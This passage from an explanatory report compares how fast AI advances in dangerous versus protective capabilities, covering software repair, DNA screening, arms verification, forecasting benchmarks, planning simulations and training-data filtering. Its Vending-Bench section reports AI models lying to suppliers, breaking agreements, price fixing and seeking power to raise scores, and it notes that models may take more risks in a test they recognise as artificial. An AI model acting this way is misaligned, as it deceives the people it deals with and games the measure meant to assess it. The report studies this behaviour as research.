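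The share patched in Glasswing so far, about an eighth, is far too low for that. But many of the reports are only weeks old, so the final share should be higher. The example also assumes that the number of flaws is fixed, but programmers keep adding code, and new flaws with it.

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that defence may be slow to benefit from AI because exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less coordination than protecting a whole system, which can require many organisations to act. However, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the richest developers will usually reach a dangerous capability first, and could use their models to repair weaknesses before others catch up. Pilz and colleagues expect this to work less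 well in biotechnology, where attackers may have a large advantage even over defenders with better models.

### Screening DNA and detecting outbreaks

Many ways of making a dangerous virus or toxin involve ordering DNA from a company that synthesises it. The company can use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. If an order matches, an expert examines it and the company checks who the customer is before filling or refusing it. AI can improve the comparison, but it can also help people evade it.

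Researchers led by Microsoft demonstrated both in a 2025 study in *Science*. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its function depends largely on the shape the chain folds into. The researchers used publicly available AI tools to rewrite the chains of toxins and other dangerous proteins while trying to preserve their shapes. Screening software, which looks for sequences similar to those of known dangerous proteins, missed many of the rewritten versions.

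The researchers then worked with the makers of the screening software to repair the weakness before publishing it. The updated software caught most of the versions that seemed likely to work. This is a good example of a complete defensive process, from finding a weakness to deploying a repair. The repair was probably easier than fixing thousands of programs because only a few suppliers had to act. The study was done entirely on computers, so it does not show how many of the rewritten proteins would have been dangerous.

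Better screening software helps only if companies use it properly. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a test in which most of the companies they ordered from shipped disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. A legal requirement to screen orders might have prevented more of those sales than a better model would have.

False alarms are another limit. Suppose one in a million orders is dangerous, and the software wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Experts would have to examine about 10,000 harmless orders for every dangerous one. If AI cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%, they would have to examine only about 1,000, which would save a great deal of work provided that the AI did not miss more of the dangerous orders.

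If screening fails, the next protection is to notice an outbreak early. Health workers collect samples, laboratories read their genetic material, analysts look for anything unusual, and officials decide what to do. AI mainly helps with the analysis, but it can also search news reports. HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital, picked up the Wuhan outbreak this way on 30 December 2019. However, it rated the report only medium for seriousness, and the human-run alert service ProMED published a more detailed warning at about the same time.

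Early warnings are valuable because infections can grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, officials who act eight days sooner face a quarter as many. But if they wait eight days for confirmation, they lose that advantage. SecureBio also runs a project that looks for new or engineered viruses in sewage, which could reveal an outbreak before doctors notice it. The project depends on sewage samples and sequencing machines, which a better language model cannot replace.

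AI has sped up the analysis of sequences and reports, and it can help design vaccines. It has done much less for sampling, clinical trials and manufacturing. Biology also has no equivalent of the software tests that score attack and repair on the same problem, so it is impossible to say how quickly AI is improving biological defence as a whole.

### Verifying arms and AI agreements

Verification begins with a government declaring what it has, such as missiles or nuclear material. Inspectors then collect evidence, compare it with the declaration, investigate anything that doesn't fit and decide whether the government has broken the agreement. Other governments then have to respond. AI can greatly speed up the comparison, but it cannot give inspectors permission to enter a building or make governments act on the findings.

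AI is well suited to searching satellite images because there are far too many for people to examine closely. In 2017, researchers at the University of Missouri trained a system to find missile sites across a large area of south-eastern China. In less than an hour, it completed a search that would take people days, with similar accuracy. However, the sites had a distinctive layout and were visible from above. A government could hide a weapon underground or in an ordinary warehouse.

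The organisation that monitors the treaty banning nuclear tests has adopted a machine-learning program called NET-VISA to work out which signals from its worldwide sensor network come from the same event. The program finds events that the older software missed, and human analysts review the results. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has also tested AI for reviewing footage from its surveillance cameras. This could save inspectors many hours of watching scenes in which nothing happens.

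These uses have gone beyond proposals, but they help with evidence that inspectors already have the right to collect. Forethought's proposed AI arms inspector would have to do much more. Both governments would need to trust that nobody had tampered with its software or built in a hidden way to leak secrets. A false accusation could destroy an agreement, so an inspector that was usually right might still not be reliable enough.

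Agreements about AI would raise a different problem, because a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one running a permitted service. Satellite images can show where large data centres are, but not what their chips are calculating. Epoch AI already uses these images, along with public permits, to estimate how much power the sites use.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the training. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the training and see whether the results matched the saved copies. Shavit and colleagues have tested methods for checking training records on small language models, but inspecting a rival state that may own undeclared chips is much harder than running a test with a cooperative developer.

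Checking where a chip is located is closer to practical use. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal can travel faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip at most 1,500 kilometres away. By December 2025, Nvidia had built software that uses this kind of timing. The method does not require advanced AI. It could help enforce limits on where chips may go, but it does not reveal what they are used for. No government is publicly known to have agreed to let a rival inspect its AI chips.

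## How fast is AI getting better at forecasting and long-term planning?

AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on questions about the next few months. They are also getting better at carrying out long plans, at least in simulations, although some of the best results involved lying and breaking agreements. It is much harder to say whether AI is getting better at judging what to aim for, because there is no agreed test for it.

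Long-term planning requires predicting events, sticking to a plan and choosing goals. A government preparing for the next pandemic, for example, has to predict how likely an outbreak is, then build laboratories and vaccine stocks over several years without losing track of the goal. It also has to decide how much to spend on protecting people who may never fall ill, when the same money could treat patients today. Researchers can test a model's predictions by waiting to see what happens, and test whether it sticks to a plan by letting it run a simulated organisation, but no later event will prove that the government chose the right goal.

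### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

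The Brier score penalises overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster gives five events an 80% chance each, and four of them happen. Each of the four adds 0.04 and the fifth adds 0.64, so the average is 0.16. Someone who was certain all five would happen would get a worse score of 0.20, because the single miss adds 1.

If the true chance of an event is $q$, a forecaster who says $p$ can expect a score of

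$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The squared difference is zero when the forecast equals $q$, the true chance. Forecasting skill can't reduce the rest, $q(1-q)$, which shrinks only if better information moves the chance closer to 0 or 1. Nobody knows how large this unavoidable error is for questions about wars or elections.

### Catching up with superforecasters

The best-known test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It compares AI with superforecasters, people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues identified as unusually accurate. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and always answering 50% earns 50. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI system 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 on average, and general-purpose models without special tuning just over 61. Someone who gave a 68.9% chance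 to everything that then happened would score 68.9.

AI has likely matched superforecasters on ForecastBench sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute expected. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, had a Brier score of 0.117 (lower is better), and that a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later. Superforecasters were still 0.017 points ahead, about a year's worth of progress, and the institute's central estimate was that AI would match them in November 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

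These systems are specialised for forecasting. Cassi's breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters out irrelevant or old material. Several models then make forecasts, and another model weighs their reasoning to produce the final probability. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind such specialised systems.

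This progress is hard to compare with the doubling times for hacking, because the rate depends on how much forecasting error is unavoidable. If perfect forecasts were possible, the fall from 0.117 to 0.102 would mean that AI's error halves about every five years. If unavoidable uncertainty kept anyone from scoring below 0.08, the avoidable part of the error would have fallen from 0.037 to 0.022, which means halving about every 16 months.

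The comparison with superforecasters also has a serious weakness, which the institute acknowledges. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and answered different questions from the newest AI systems. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, but the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and the institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that the human forecasts are two years old. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound.

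The result also depends on the type of question. ForecastBench generates some of its questions automatically from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts, and AI matched superforecasters on these in May 2026. The rest come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and more often require judgement about a one-off event. Superforecasters led the highest-scoring AI on these by 80.3 to 75.8 in April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). By July, Cassi's system ranked slightly above the superforecasters.

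Even that ranking may overstate forecasters' skill. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points out that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, which is already a good forecast. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 did worse than they would have by copying the price. None, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, did demonstrably better once Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons.

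### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and AI answer the same questions in the same season. A team of ten professional forecasters competes with the ten best AI systems, or bots, which Metaculus selects by their results on other questions. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The figures up to spring 2026 come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the latest from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

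| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes zero |

The bots showed no steady improvement against the professionals for a year, then nearly closed the gap by spring 2026. The early scores are so uncertain that the bots may have been improving all along, or not at all. Individual results changed more clearly between the last two seasons. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer.

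Only the best bots are this good. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the professionals. The questions also cover a limited kind of forecasting. Typical examples, according to Metaculus, are how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March.

Results from the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete individually, are consistent with this. A bot from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026, behind two people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August another bot was leading the summer contest and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, but had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. Each contest has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who wins.

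ForecastBench and Metaculus both use only questions about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data. Metaculus also hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Tests on past events are less trustworthy because a web search may return an article written after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that scored 0.108 on such a test, slightly better than the 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of the search results, which might be enough to explain the difference.

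AI forecasting could be very useful even if it never got better than this, because it is much cheaper than hiring human forecasters. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7% chance, citing 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so few institutions do it, and only for their most important questions.

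We don't yet know whether AI will go far beyond human forecasters. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who are sceptical of claims about superintelligence, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They think people are already near the limit set by unavoidable uncertainty, the $q(1-q)$ in the formula. Alexander disagrees with much of their wider view but considers this prediction a good test of it, and expects a fairly clear answer within a year or two. Both sides would expect a tie between AI and superforecasters in late 2026.

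### Forecasts that planners need

To choose between policies, a government needs conditional forecasts of what would happen under each, such as the chance of a food shortage if it bans grain exports. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such forecasts in about 2025 and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The researchers Alexander spoke to thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters at conditional forecasting, and expected it to improve gradually.

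An accurate conditional forecast can still mislead people about the effect of a decision. Suppose governments usually send warships to a region when a war is already likely. A forecaster could then correctly say that war is more likely if the ships sail, even if sending them makes war less likely. To find the effect of sending them, the forecaster has to compare situations that are otherwise alike. Ten relevant yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations to consider, which would be impractical for a person, but an AI system would only need more computing power.

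Researchers can't usually check forecasts of a decision's effects, because nobody can rerun history with that decision changed. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play the game forward many times to measure the effect. The real world is harder to predict than a game, but the experiment should show whether AI is much worse at causal questions than at ordinary forecasting questions.

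Wargames come closer to a real crisis. Language models play the leaders of rival states, and researchers record whether they negotiate, threaten or attack. Wargames can show whether a model escalates more readily than people given the same scenario. They are weaker evidence of whether the model's choices were wise, because the game's designers or another model decide how the rival reacts. Counting hostile moves doesn't show this either, since a threat can prevent a war or start one. A model may also take more risks if it recognises that the crisis is not real.

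Most questions in forecasting tournaments resolve within months, so there is little evidence about how well AI forecasts decades ahead, which matters most for long-term planning. AI systems and top human forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, for example, they put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year at 5%, and AI then solved one.

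This makes it hard to know how to treat an unwelcome forecast. When Alexander asked about a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, decided that the question was probably too different from those these systems have been shown to forecast well. This argument is reasonable, but a politician could use it to dismiss almost any forecast about an unprecedented event.

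Relying on AI could also remove some of the benefits of making forecasts. Harford argues that scenario planning is valuable partly because it makes experts and decision makers think through the possibilities together. Research by Tetlock and others suggests that taking part in forecasting tournaments reduces political polarisation. An official who only receives a number from an AI system gets neither benefit.

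### Carrying out a plan for a year

To carry out a long plan, a model must make thousands of decisions without a ruinous mistake. A model with a 99% chance of avoiding one each day has only a 2.6% chance of getting through a year. If the daily chance is 99.9%, the yearly chance is 69%. METR's time horizons measure performance on single tasks, not the ability to keep an organisation going.

Vending-Bench 2, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, comes closer to measuring long-term planning. A model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices, paying daily fees and haggling with suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers try to take advantage of the model, and the score is the average of five runs. A model has to keep track of its business over many millions of tokens, so it can fail by forgetting what it has ordered as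 well as by making a bad deal.

In a competitive version of the vending simulation in summer 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), and also lied to suppliers.

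Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all used deception or sought power to make more money. The company found no such behaviour in Opus 4.8, although that model still took part in some price fixing and had worse results than its predecessors. A higher balance may therefore partly reflect a willingness to behave unethically, as well as better planning. For a protective use such as running a vaccine programme, a planner that breaks agreements would be worse even if it hit its targets, because suppliers and other governments would stop trusting it.

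Real deployments have gone less well than simulations, though the evidence is limited and old. Futurism describes an experiment in which one AI agent ran a vending kiosk at a newspaper's offices and another acted as its chief executive. Starting with $1,000, they ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business. Newer models would probably do better, but people in a real office will create difficulties that a simulation's designers didn't anticipate.

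Models can also reach a distant goal very inefficiently. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the video game Pokémon Red in May 2026, but took about 112,000 steps, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Persistence is enough in a game where mistakes only waste time, but a planner in a pandemic or a war may not get a second attempt.

These results suggest that AI is getting better at carrying out long plans, but they do not give a reliable rate of improvement. A model's balance in the competitive version depends on which rivals it faces, and the published results do not separate the effect of better planning from that of greater willingness to cheat.

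### Can AI learn what is worth aiming for?

The computer scientist Wei Dai worries that AI's philosophical and strategic competence will lag behind its abilities in maths and coding. Forethought, which interviewed Dai in June 2026, describes this as a concern that the wisdom of leading AI systems could fall dangerously far behind their raw capabilities.

AI tends to improve more slowly at tasks whose results a program can't check, and philosophy is an extreme case. Philosophers disagree about the answers to their questions and about what would make an answer correct (the subject of metaphilosophy). A model rewarded for convincing its graders may learn to reason better or just to persuade better, and nobody can reliably tell which. Such a model could invent a powerful technology before anyone has good reason to trust its advice on whether to use it.

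Slow progress is more dangerous when people can't see which problems remain unsolved, and Dai writes that many of the philosophical problems relevant to AI safety are not legible to most people outside philosophy. A company would immediately notice if its model wrote programs that crashed, but it might never notice that the model had helped it reach a bad answer to a moral question, or that its decision involved a moral question at all.

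A little evidence supports Dai's prediction. METR found that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which fits the prediction because the same models match skilled people at programming. But using human scores as the standard assumes that the humans were right.

Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* replies that if people ever get philosophical questions right, they must have some way of doing so, and AI can plausibly imitate it. Models learn from a vast amount of human argument, including many cases where someone points out a mistake and others accept the correction. The essay describes possible future models that are much like current ones, but better, and that can make competent philosophical decisions without having solved every question. On this view, AI can do philosophy without a theory of metaphilosophy, as human philosophers have.

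That reply is persuasive for ordinary errors that a careful reader can recognise, such as a contradiction or an ignored objection. It is weaker for questions that people have argued about for centuries without agreement. A model trained on both sides would learn the arguments very well, but its training would not show which side was right.

In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Leong accepts that intelligence is easier to train than wisdom because developers can use problems with known solutions or simulators, but thinks they can use the same methods for wisdom if they are more careful. Leong also suggests that wisdom could build on itself, since a wiser system is better at telling good advice from bad and at noticing which assumptions to question. This is only a proposal, and a system with poor judgement might build on its mistakes in the same way.

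Progress in forecasting gives some support to Leong's view, because it shows that AI can learn part of what people call judgement when the outcomes eventually become known. De Neufville used to think AI's lack of lived experience would hold it back. He now thinks human forecasters often rely on judgement because thorough research would take too long, whereas an AI system can do the research. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from official Ethiopian documents. This approach works when there are enough similar past cases to learn from. A government could not use it to decide how to weigh the interests of people alive today against those of future generations.

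Commercial demand is another reason to expect progress, because companies and governments would pay a great deal for better advice. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* says the market may well produce forecasting tools for profitable uses such as financial trading, but that there is much less commercial pressure to build tools for ethical reasoning. Alexander met a founder who said that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. A trader soon finds out whether advice was good, but a minister who asks for moral advice may never find out, and can easily end up paying for advice that sounds wise or supports what the minister already wanted to do.

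## How large is the gap, and is it growing?

The best evidence that the gap is growing comes from computer security, where AI seems to be improving faster at exploiting flaws than at repairing them. In other domains the answer depends heavily on what is measured, and the rates of progress are mostly unknown. Hacking and negotiation may depend on a single underlying ability, known as a general factor, which would explain why scores in many domains rise together. If so, a model that gets better at one should also get better at the other.

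### One ability or many?

Researchers extract a general factor from a table of test scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, did this in three steps:

1. They rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had an average of 0 and the same spread.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differed most.
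3. They took each model's weighted sum as its general capability score, and calculated how much of the variation in the whole table this one number captured.

With 12 benchmarks, the general score captured 70.8% of the variation among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which had not been trained to chat. The share depends mainly on how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If each of $b$ benchmarks has the same correlation $r$ with every other, the general score captures

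$$\frac{1+(b-1)r}{b}$$

of the variation. For 12 unrelated benchmarks this is only 8%. The chat models' scores had an average correlation of 0.675, for which the formula gives 70%, almost exactly what Ren and colleagues found. A dominant general factor therefore means little more than that models which do well on one test usually do well on the others. It doesn't explain why.

Epoch AI finds a similar pattern in newer data. Its benchmarks rank models similarly, with a median correlation of 0.73. The correlation is nearly as high between fields such as maths and coding (0.68) as within them (0.79). Because of this agreement, Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. But in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the general component captures only about half the variation in the index's data. That is less than in the other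 studies, perhaps because the data include tests of video and computer use.

Two studies found a stronger general factor. It accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and 79% among 96 model versions in Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026). Both used scores from the company Artificial Analysis, so neither independently confirms the other.

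Benchmark scores agree partly because models improve over time. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test, even if the tests measure unrelated skills. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half the variation in the general factor. Adjusting for it lowered the factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the sample was too small to be sure the drop was real. Even after the adjustment, the standard statistical test supported only one factor. Three factors still predicted scores on tests of professional work slightly better than a single index, explaining 81% of the variation instead of 77%, although this advantage disappeared with some prediction methods.

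Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but they improve together because customers want all of them and developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

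Some weak evidence supports the contingent world. Epoch AI found a faint second component, which it calls "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it. These models are unusually good at acting as agents and comparatively bad at maths and vision, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the weakness in maths may be disappearing.

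In a deep world, AI would get better at mediation and arms inspection as it got better at everything else, but in a contingent world somebody has to pay for the improvement, and few customers will. Existing benchmarks can't show which world we are in because they hardly cover such skills. Epoch AI's general index barely covered even hacking, so the group had to add 34 security benchmarks to build a separate index for it.

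### Which safety tests track general ability?

Ren and colleagues examined whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. If they don't, a company can present an ordinary improvement in its models as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. Around half of the benchmarks closely tracked general ability. For example, a test of how well models satisfy users in conversation had a 79% correlation with the general score. For comparison, the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests, have a correlation of about 82% with each other.

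Scores on other safety benchmarks fell as models became more capable. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, had correlations of −28% to −43% with general ability. The strongest correlations, 81% to 88%, were between general ability and scores on questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking. Among the models of 2024, then, greater general ability usually came with more dangerous knowledge but not with more resistance to misuse. This does not show that protective capabilities lag behind, because the safety benchmarks mostly tested how models behave, and none tested whether they could negotiate a treaty or detect an outbreak.

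Later work suggests caution about such correlations. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models. One test asks the model to judge whether an agent's recorded actions are unsafe. Scores on this test had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a general knowledge test when they counted both missed dangers and false alarms, but only 0.16 when they counted just false alarms. Small samples were also misleading. Two of the safety tests seemed to trade off strongly across seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but this pattern disappeared across 18 models.

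*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, also concludes that capability and safety only partly improve together. It reports that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerabilities much more than one would expect from their general improvement. Safe behaviour therefore seems to need deliberate work, while models acquired hazardous knowledge without it.

### When faster progress shortens the gap

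If one ability does drive both domains, the gap between them is mostly a fixed delay. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places benchmarks on the same scale as models, much as chess puzzles can have Elo ratings. Suppose that attacks become dangerous once models reach an ability of $C_D$, that a protective tool becomes good enough at $C_P$, and that ability rises by $v$ points a year. The protection then arrives later than the danger by

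$$\frac{C_P-C_D}{v}$$

years. If the thresholds are 150 and 165 points and ability rises by 15 points a year, the delay is 12 months. At 30 points a year it is six months. The protective task is still just as much harder than the dangerous one, but models cover the distance sooner. The adoption lag need not shrink with it.

METR's comparison of domains partly supports this picture, since the delay looked roughly fixed for computer use but not for self-driving. METR had data on few domains where AI can only do very short tasks, and could not say whether AI would catch up or stagnate in them.

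Two skills can be strongly correlated and still improve at different rates. Suppose the time horizon for hacking doubles every four months and the horizon for mediation every eight, both starting at one hour. Each new model beats the last at both, so the rank correlation is perfect. But mediation reaches a 16-hour horizon 16 months after hacking does, and a 256-hour horizon 32 months after. The delay grows with task difficulty, though doubling the speed of all progress would still halve it at every level.

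A delay measured in months can also shrink without the slower side catching up. AISI reports that the best downloadable models are fewer months behind the best closed ones at hacking than they used to be. The downloadable models may have caught up somewhat, or all models may be improving faster, so that the same gap in ability takes fewer months to cover.

### The domains side by side

| Domain | Best measure | Latest level | Rate of change | Evidence | Real use |
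|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Time horizons and test networks | Two models took over AISI's hardest network in every completed run | Doubled every 4.7 months to February 2026, perhaps faster since | Good, except against active defenders | Criminals and states use it; the added harm is unknown |
| Biological weapons | Expert comparisons and uplift trials | Above experts on written questions; modest help to beginners in the laboratory | Fast on questions, unknown in the laboratory | Fair, but the main trial dates from 2025 | A few suspected attempts |
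| Nuclear and conventional weapons | No good public test | Unknown | Unknown | Very weak | Unclear |
| Negotiation | Share of possible joint gains | Best models above business students | Unknown | Fair for simple bargaining | Prototypes and pilots |
| Software repair | Patches that survive thorough checks | About half on hard flaws | Unknown, probably slower than exploiting | Fair | Wide, with a large backlog |
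| Biological defence | No common test | Updated screening catches most redesigned toxins | Unknown | Weak | DNA screening and outbreak alerts |
| Arms verification | No common test | Finds missile sites about as accurately as people | Unknown | Weak | Monitoring of the nuclear test ban |
| Forecasting | Contests with top human forecasters | Roughly equal over a few months | Nearly closed the gap in about a year | Good for short-term questions | Cheap commercial systems |
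| Long-term planning | Simulated businesses | Can run one for a year, sometimes dishonestly | Improving at an unknown rate | Weak | Small experiments |

Measured against human performance, AI's dangerous capabilities are not clearly ahead of its coordination capabilities. The best models beat PhD-level experts on biology questions, but they also beat business students at bargaining and match superforecasters. However, the people in these comparisons differ widely in expertise, and beating students who have just taken a negotiation course is much easier than beating a diplomat with 30 years of experience.

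Rates of progress are harder to compare, because only hacking has a usable doubling time. Epoch AI has separate indices for maths, software and hacking, but its *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using them to compare long-term progress. The method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The indices can show a sudden jump, such as Claude Mythos Preview's in hacking, but not whether hacking has improved faster than maths over several years.

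Whether a gap is growing can also depend on the units. If one skill has a horizon of two hours and another of one hour, and both double three times, the difference grows from one hour to eight while the ratio stays at two. Epoch AI treats its index as a linear scale, on which a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere. Lewis disagrees in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, arguing that, as with IQ, the size of each step depends on the assumptions used to build the scale. Comparing dates avoids some of this problem, because saying that AI could do one task 18 months before another is meaningful whatever the scale.

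An average score also doesn't show how many successes an attacker or a defender needs. Suppose a model succeeds half the time at both breaking in and repairing flaws, with each attempt independent. An attacker who tries ten times gets in at least once 99.9% of the time. A defender with ten flaws to repair, and one try at each, fixes all of them only 0.1% of the time. Equal averages can therefore leave a very large gap in practice, at least where one success is enough for the attacker. Morris and colleagues make the related point that tracking only a model's general level of ability could leave people surprised by a sudden spike in one dangerous skill.

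### Direct comparisons and spending

Heldt and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison by testing models on both exploiting and patching the same flaws. Their results suggest that the gap is growing, but the evidence for this comes from only two OpenAI models.

None of the studies behind the table tests the same models on both a dangerous capability and a coordination capability (negotiation, verification or forecasting). Even in computer security, researchers measure attack far more often than defence. Only one of the roughly fifteen benchmarks in Epoch AI's hacking index is explicitly about defence. In that benchmark, models read reports about threats and write rules for detecting them.

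The evidence on spending and adoption is also lopsided. Anthropic has offered up to $100 million for Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. Epoch AI reports that one participant, Palo Alto Networks, said leading models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, and that Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers. These are the companies' own accounts, but they show that large organisations already use AI for defence.

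The studies behind the table give no comparable totals for negotiation, deliberation or forecasting tools. The surveys of diplomats and public servants asked how people use AI and what they think of it, not what their employers spend on it. They may also miss some use, because a diplomat can use an ordinary chatbot to prepare for talks. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. AI security probably gets much more money than AI for negotiation, but these figures can't show whether it gets five times as much or a hundred times as much.

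## Can helpful capabilities be advanced without advancing dangerous ones?

To some extent, developers can advance helpful capabilities without advancing dangerous ones. They can keep a language model from learning most dangerous biology without making it noticeably worse at other subjects. But when the Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit a model's hacking ability, most of it remained. Some helpful capabilities are also dangerous in themselves, and no training method can fix that. For example, a tool that lets governments trust each other's promises about weapons could also help companies fix prices.

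### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A model can't easily learn facts that its training data leave out. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well this protects against biological misuse. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), and filtered the data for some of them:

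1. A program searched each document for terms such as "pathogen" and kept every document with fewer than two of them.
2. A small AI model read the other documents and estimated how likely each was to contain knowledge related to biological weapons.
3. The program discarded the documents that scored above a threshold.

More than 90% of documents passed the first check and skipped the second step, so filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version dropped the second step and discarded everything the first check caught. The filtered models did no better than chance on one type of question about the unwanted knowledge. The researchers found no overall loss of ability outside biology.

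Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new text. O'Brien and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their models on 305 million tokens of text related to the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted relearning that knowledge for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards.

This is a strong result for such a cheap method, but 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' training text, and the attack took 17 hours on two processors. An attacker could probably do more. O'Brien and colleagues think good text may be harder to get than computing power. Their text came from a research collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, and text about truly dangerous methods would presumably be harder to obtain.

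Newer methods make the knowledge harder to restore. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. An ordinary model could match their largest filtered model on medicine with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering worked better on larger models, although the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters.

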